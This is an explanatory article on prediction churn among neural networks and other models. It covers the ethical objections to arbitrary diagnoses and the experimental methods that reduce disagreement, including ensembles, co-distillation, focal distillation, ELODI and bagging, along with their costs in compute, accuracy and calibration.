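Critics object that if another random seed would have changed a patient's diagnosis, nothing about the patient explains the diagnosis they got. Zech and colleagues compare such a diagnosis to a coin flip, and argue that an algorithm violates justice, one of the basic principles of medical research ethics, if it treats identical patients differently. Marx and colleagues conclude that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

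According to Lockfisch and colleagues, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently a moral problem unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients arguably have such a right, because they are entitled to informed consent and to consistent, evidence-based treatment.

If every lender relies on the same model, an applicant whom it rejects by chance is rejected everywhere. Using models that disagree can protect applicants from this, because someone rejected by one lender can try another.

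Defenders of using a single model can argue that the alternatives are no more accurate, so switching would help some patients and harm about as many others. The cases on which models disagree are also often uncertain ones, where any classifier has to set a cutoff. Once a network is in use, it normally gives identical images the same label, so patients with identical images receive different answers only if the hospital updates the network or another hospital uses a different one.

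Hsu and Calmon give some support to the point about uncertainty, because comparing labels exaggerates disagreement on near-ties. Their measure, Rashomon capacity, compares the models' predicted probabilities instead. It ranges from 1, when all models give the same probabilities, to the number of classes, when each class gets 100% from some model. With two classes, it is 1.0002 if two models give 51% to opposite classes, and 1.64 if they give 95%.

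But near-ties don't explain every conflict. Hsu and Calmon also show that networks with similar overall performance gave very different probabilities for the same CIFAR-10 image. And if a case really is uncertain, a single confident label hides that from the doctor and the patient. The objection is then less to using chance than to presenting its result as a finding about the patient.

Radiologists are also inconsistent. Zech and colleagues cite a study of abdominal and pelvic CT scans in which radiologists disagreed with each other's readings 30% of the time and with their own earlier readings 25% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the networks' figures because the tasks and measures differ, but they weaken the assumption that a patient would get a consistent answer without the software.

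Predictions can also be more uncertain for one group than another, even among models with equal overall accuracy. In a second set of ProPublica records, on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found that models within one percentage point of the best could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. These are again the shares of people whose predictions could change, so they don't show how often an actual update would affect either group.

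## Experiments that reduce disagreement, and what they cost

On ImageNet, training two networks to match each other's predictions cuts churn by about a quarter. This doubles the compute needed for training but doesn't lower accuracy. Averaging 16 independent runs cuts negative flips by about three quarters, but 16 networks have to process every image. Methods that train a new model to agree more with the one it replaces prevent many new mistakes but leave more of the old ones uncorrected.

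Each method changes one suspected cause of churn, so the results are also evidence about the causes.

### Why ensembles agree more

An ensemble averages the class scores of several runs, so random differences between the runs partly cancel out. Zhao and colleagues treat each run's scores for a given image as a random draw with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Averaging $m$ independent runs leaves the mean unchanged and divides the covariance by $m$. For two such ensembles of the same design, the difference in scores is then approximately

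$$\text{Difference} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; \frac{2\Sigma}{m}\right)$$

It shrinks towards zero as the ensembles grow.

Suppose that for one image, the "cat" score minus the "dog" score is normally distributed across training runs, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 69% of single runs predict "cat", and two runs disagree 43% of the time. Averaging the scores of 16 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, so 98% of these ensembles predict "cat" and two ensembles disagree only 4% of the time. But if the mean difference is only 0.1, averaging reduces disagreement only from 50% to 49%. Averaging reduces disagreement most on images where the runs lean clearly towards one class, even if that class is wrong.

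Zhao and colleagues tested this model with 256 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. For the images they examined, the distances between the scores of random ensembles followed the distribution predicted from the individual networks.

Yan and colleagues found that replacing one ResNet-18 with another gave 6.44% negative flips, while replacing one ensemble of 16 with another gave only 1.70%. The ensembles were also more accurate, with about 26% error instead of 30%, but this explains little of the drop, because at the single networks' relative negative flip rate they would still have had 5.9% negative flips. As the ensembles grew, their error soon stopped falling, but negative flips continued to fall.

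Averaging can't remove every difference between two designs. A ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 have different mean scores on many images, and larger ensembles only estimate those means more precisely. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, negative flips between ensembles of these two designs levelled off above zero as the ensembles grew.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since the 16 networks have 187 million weights in total, compared with 12 million for one. Summers and Dinneen propose two methods that need less computation and reduce variation between runs without longer training. One is a faster form of ensembling. The other averages one network's predictions over several altered copies of each test image.

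### Disagreement and the benefit of averaging

Averaging is also a tool for proving that two models must agree, even if nobody ever builds the ensemble. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use it for models that predict numbers. They define disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions:

$$D(f_1, f_2) = E\left[(f_1(x) - f_2(x))^2\right]$$

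Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two models' errors on an input, meaning prediction minus true value. The true value cancels when one error is subtracted from the other, so $r_1 - r_2$ is the difference between the predictions. For any two numbers,

$$(r_1 - r_2)^2 = 2r_1^2 + 2r_2^2 - (r_1 + r_2)^2$$

Now take the midpoint model $\bar f$, which predicts the average of the two predictions. Its error is $(r_1 + r_2)/2$, so the last term is four times its squared error. Averaging over all inputs, with MSE for the mean squared error, gives the midpoint identity:

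$$D(f_1, f_2) = 2\left(\text{MSE}(f_1) + \text{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\right)$$

For example, if the true value is 10 and the models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16. The midpoint is 11, with a squared error of 1. The identity gives 2 × (4 + 16 − 2) = 36, which is the squared difference between 8 and 14. Two models can therefore differ greatly only if averaging their predictions would greatly reduce the error.

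Eaton and colleagues apply this to stacking, which trains $k$ base models independently and then finds the linear combination of their predictions with the lowest error. Let $\bar R_k$ be the expected error of the best combination of $k$ models. If two teams each stack $k$ models, the midpoint of their results is one possible combination of all $2k$ models. On average, its error can't be lower than $\bar R_{2k}$, so the identity gives

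$$E[D(f_1, f_2)] \leq 4\left(\bar R_k - \bar R_{2k}\right)$$

For instance, if doubling the number of base models from 8 to 16 lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.098, two independent stacks of 8 have an expected disagreement of at most 0.008, which is four times the drop in error. Disagreement can be low even when the models are inaccurate, as long as doubling their number would barely reduce the error. Eaton and colleagues also show that no constant smaller than 4 works in every case.

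The practical advice is to keep doubling the number of models, $k$, until the error on held-out data stops falling much. If the labels lie between 0 and 1, a suitable $k$ always exists, but guaranteeing that the next doubling lowers the error by less than 0.01 could take up to $2^{100}$ models. Eaton and colleagues expect error to level off much sooner in practice.

The bound limits the average squared difference between two models' numerical predictions, not how often their labels differ. If the models give a class 51% and 49%, the squared difference is only 0.0004, but the label can change. An average squared difference of 0.008 also allows the predictions to differ by 0.2 or more on up to 20% of inputs.

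A similar bound holds for neural networks, because the average of two networks is a network of twice the size. The bound applies only if each network is nearly as accurate as the best possible network of the same size, including networks of other designs. Ordinary training of a fixed design, such as a ResNet, does not guarantee this.

### Training two networks to agree

Co-distillation requires a second network only during training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two networks at the same time on the same images, with a penalty for differences between their probabilities $p$ and $q$:

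$$L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{SKL}(p_i, q_i)$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss, SKL is the symmetric divergence described earlier, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the developer keeps one network and discards the other.

They also tested an entropy term, which rewards a network for concentrating its probability on few classes. Both ideas come from their lemma about margins, described earlier. The entropy term widens the margins, while co-distillation shortens the distance between two networks' probabilities. Here are the results for ResNet-v2-50 on ImageNet, with calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

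| Training | Training cost | Accuracy | Churn | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 76.0% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| Entropy term only | 1× | 76.4% | 14.9% | 6.2 |
| Distillation from an ensemble of two | 3× | 75.8% | 12.9% | 2.1 |
| Co-distillation, older cross-entropy penalty | 2× | 76.1% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
| Co-distillation, symmetric penalty | 2× | 76.7% | 11.5% | 2.4 |
| Co-distillation plus entropy term | 2× | 76.6% | 11.1% | 3.9 |

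The churn figures compare networks from separate training runs, not the two networks trained to match each other. Co-distillation probably reduces churn for the same reason an ensemble does. Each network learns partly from another with different random choices, so its predictions move towards what the two have in common.

Raising confidence alone made calibration much worse and hardly reduced churn, which is plausible because giving the leading class more probability doesn't change which class leads. Co-distillation reduced churn even though it made the networks less confident, so low confidence by itself doesn't seem to cause churn.

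The choice of penalty also affects calibration. The older version of co-distillation had nearly the same churn as the symmetric version, but about five times the calibration error.

Co-distillation with the symmetric penalty cut churn by a fifth to two fifths across the five datasets, and accuracy rose on all of them. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report the setting with the lowest churn for each method, so the treated networks may perform slightly worse on new images than these results suggest.

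New mistakes, or negative flips, fell less than total churn did. The churn among correctly classified images implies that negative flips on ImageNet fell from 4.5% to 3.9% with co-distillation, and to 3.3% with the entropy term added. Much of the remaining improvement came from images that both networks got wrong but labeled differently, which fell from 6.3% to 3.6% with co-distillation and to 4.4% with the entropy term added. These splits are less certain than the totals because churn among correct images varied more between co-distilled networks.

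### Matching the old model

Co-distillation makes independent runs more alike, but a company updating a product wants its new model to agree with the specific model it replaces. Copying the old model would remove all churn but correct no mistakes. A useful experiment therefore measures how closely a new model can match the old one while still improving on it.

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, treat this as a problem with a constraint: minimise the new model's loss while keeping its divergence from the old model below a limit. Let $p$ be the true class probabilities for an image, $g$ the old model's probabilities and $h$ the new model's. With cross-entropy loss and a price $\mu$ on divergence, the quantity to minimise is, apart from a constant,

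$$-\sum_j (p_j + \mu g_j) \ln h_j$$

The minimum is a weighted average of the truth and the old model:

$$h = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) g, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+\mu}$$

Distillation leads to the same solution as constraining how much the new model's probabilities can differ from the old model's. It trains the new model on a mixture of the recorded labels, with weight $\lambda$, and the old model's probabilities, with weight $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the new model is trained only to copy the old one. Because the constraint applies to probabilities, label churn has to be measured separately.

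Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more. For each method, they looked for the lowest churn at which the new model was at least as accurate as one trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, churn was 52.0% for training from scratch, 47.6% when training started from the old model's weights, 44.6% with a form of co-distillation and 29.1% with distillation from the old model. The order was similar on SVHN, where distillation lowered churn from 32.1% to 22.6%. Models trained on so few examples are much less accurate than usual, so these percentages are of little use for estimating churn in a full-sized classifier.

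Yan and colleagues developed a variant called focal distillation, which puts more weight on images that the old model classifies correctly. They add this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\sum_{i} \left[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{old model right on } x_i)\right] \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert s_{\text{new}}(x_i) - s_{\text{old}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is a model's class scores before softmax. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, a training image that the old model classified correctly counts six times as much as one it got wrong. The next table shows results for replacing one ResNet-18 with another on ImageNet. The old model's error was 30.24%, except in the last row, where both models were ensembles.

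| Treatment of the new model | Error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| More weight on images the old model got right, no distillation | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Distillation only on images the old model got right | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Ordinary distillation (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 20) | 33.55% | 6.94% |
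| Ensembles of 16, no distillation | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Extra training on images the old model got right had little effect on churn. Training on the old model's scores reduced it far more, probably because the scores contain information about how the old model separates similar classes. The new model also had to learn from the scores on images the old model got wrong. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues found the same with a different loss. An older method by Cormier and colleagues uses the old model's predictions only where they are correct, and its churn on CIFAR-10 was 45.8%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary distillation.

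Networks that start from the same weights can still disagree. On iNaturalist, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned both networks from the same pretrained weights, and 7.77% of the images were still negative flips, which the old network classified correctly and the new one did not. Focal distillation reduced this to 2.71%, but the error rate rose from 41.06% to 41.78%.

When a ResNet-50 replaced a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, focal distillation lowered negative flips (new mistakes) from 4.89% to 2.90% of images but raised the new model's error from 25.85% to 26.32%. The half-point rise in error understates the loss, because the new model corrected fewer of the old model's mistakes. The error rates imply that these corrections, or positive flips, fell from 9.3% to 6.8% of images, a drop of 2.5 points that outweighed the 2.0-point drop in new mistakes.

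### Distilling an ensemble instead

Zhao and colleagues avoid this dependence on the old model with a method called ELODI. For each version of a product, they train eight networks of the same design with different seeds and average their scores. They then train one more network to match these averages, with a penalty for mismatches on the ten highest-scoring classes, and deploy only that network. If both the old and new versions are trained this way, each is close to the average for its design and has less random variation.

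ELODI lowered negative flips from 4.30% to 2.11% for the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. The new model's error fell from 24.66% to 23.10%, although the old model's rose from 30.24% to 30.95%. Ensembles of eight had only slightly fewer negative flips, at 1.95%. ELODI requires nine training runs per version instead of one, but predictions take no more compute than before.

Comparing ELODI's result directly with focal distillation's 2.90% overstates ELODI's advantage. The untreated update had 4.89% negative flips in the focal distillation experiments and 4.30% in the ELODI experiments. Relative to these baselines, ELODI cut negative flips by 51% and focal distillation by 41%.

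The difference is clearer when the old model is weak. In another experiment, the old ResNet-18 had learned from half the images of each class, and its error was about 34%:

| New ResNet-50, trained on all images | Error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 24.66% | 3.52% |
| Focal distillation | 33.06% | 2.65% |
| ELODI | 23.10% | 2.21% |

Focal distillation prevented some new mistakes but gave up most of the improvement from the new network and the extra data.

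A practical drawback of ELODI is that most existing products use an old model that wasn't trained this way. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues add a second penalty for differences from the old model's scores, which brings back some of the tendency to copy its mistakes.

### When the training data change

Most of these experiments compared networks trained on the same images. Prastalo and Jablonka instead studied churn from resampled training data, using nine chemistry datasets rather than images. They drew random samples of molecules with replacement, called bootstraps, and trained a small network on each. Churn between pairs of these networks was 8.0% to 21.8%, far more than their accuracy gaps.

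Ensembles of five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample did not reliably reduce churn. They reduced it from 21.8% to 17.2% on one dataset but changed it by at most 0.6 percentage points on the other eight. Such an ensemble averages out the effects of the seeds but not the effect of the sample, which all five networks share. Varying the strength of weight decay on three datasets had no detectable effect on churn.

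Bagging averages the predictions of networks trained on different bootstrap samples of the training set. Bagging five networks cut churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset without reducing accuracy, but it required five times as much training compute.

The experiment probably overstates how much bagging would help with newly collected data. One bootstrap contains about 63% of the available molecules, and two share about 40%. But the five bootstraps used for each bagged model together contain over 99%, so two bagged models are trained on almost the same molecules. They would probably disagree more if each had its own new dataset.

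Prastalo and Jablonka also propose twin-bootstrap, which combines bagging with co-distillation. Two networks learn from different bootstrap samples, with a penalty for differences between their probabilities, and the final prediction is their average. With about the same amount of computation as bagging with two networks, twin-bootstrap reduced churn by a further 45% in the median dataset. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points on a dataset about the heat stability of porous materials.

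The one check on images used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds, a two-class set of bird pictures. Twin-bootstrap lowered churn from 11.1% to 5.0% and accuracy from 87.6% to 87.2%. The penalty had to be much weaker than for the chemistry networks, because accuracy fell to 62% at the original strength. The comparison is with single networks, so it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of averaging two networks that together have seen more of the data.

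The earlier CIFAR-100 experiments with small training sets showed that new training images add to disagreement among image classifiers. The Waterbirds result suggests that the chemistry findings may also hold for images, but it covers only five runs on one dataset with two classes.

### Stable mistakes and lost diversity

A model that always gives the same wrong label has no churn. On ImageNet, co-distillation lowered the error rate from 24.0% to 23.3%, but the share of images to which two runs gave the same wrong label rose from 13.3% to 15.7%. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that low churn doesn't show whether a model is consistently right or consistently wrong. A developer who chose models by churn alone could therefore end up with more mistakes that persist across runs.

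Lower disagreement can also make ensembles less useful. The midpoint identity can be rearranged as

$$\text{MSE}(\bar f) = \frac{\text{MSE}(f_1) + \text{MSE}(f_2)}{2} - \frac{D(f_1, f_2)}{4}$$

If a method makes two models agree more without making either more accurate, the average of their predictions becomes less accurate. For example, training the earlier ResNet-50 to imitate ALIGN would remove some of the accuracy gained by combining them. It would also make them less useful as checks on each other, since a shared mistake doesn't show up as a disagreement.

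If a person can review some of the predictions, disagreement between runs can help choose which ones. Prastalo and Jablonka trained one extra model on a new bootstrap sample and ranked the test molecules by how unstable their predictions were. The top 30% accounted for 48% to 83% of all label changes among ten runs, depending on the dataset. This method requires one additional training run and leaves the deployed model unchanged, but it can't find molecules that every run mislabels in the same way.
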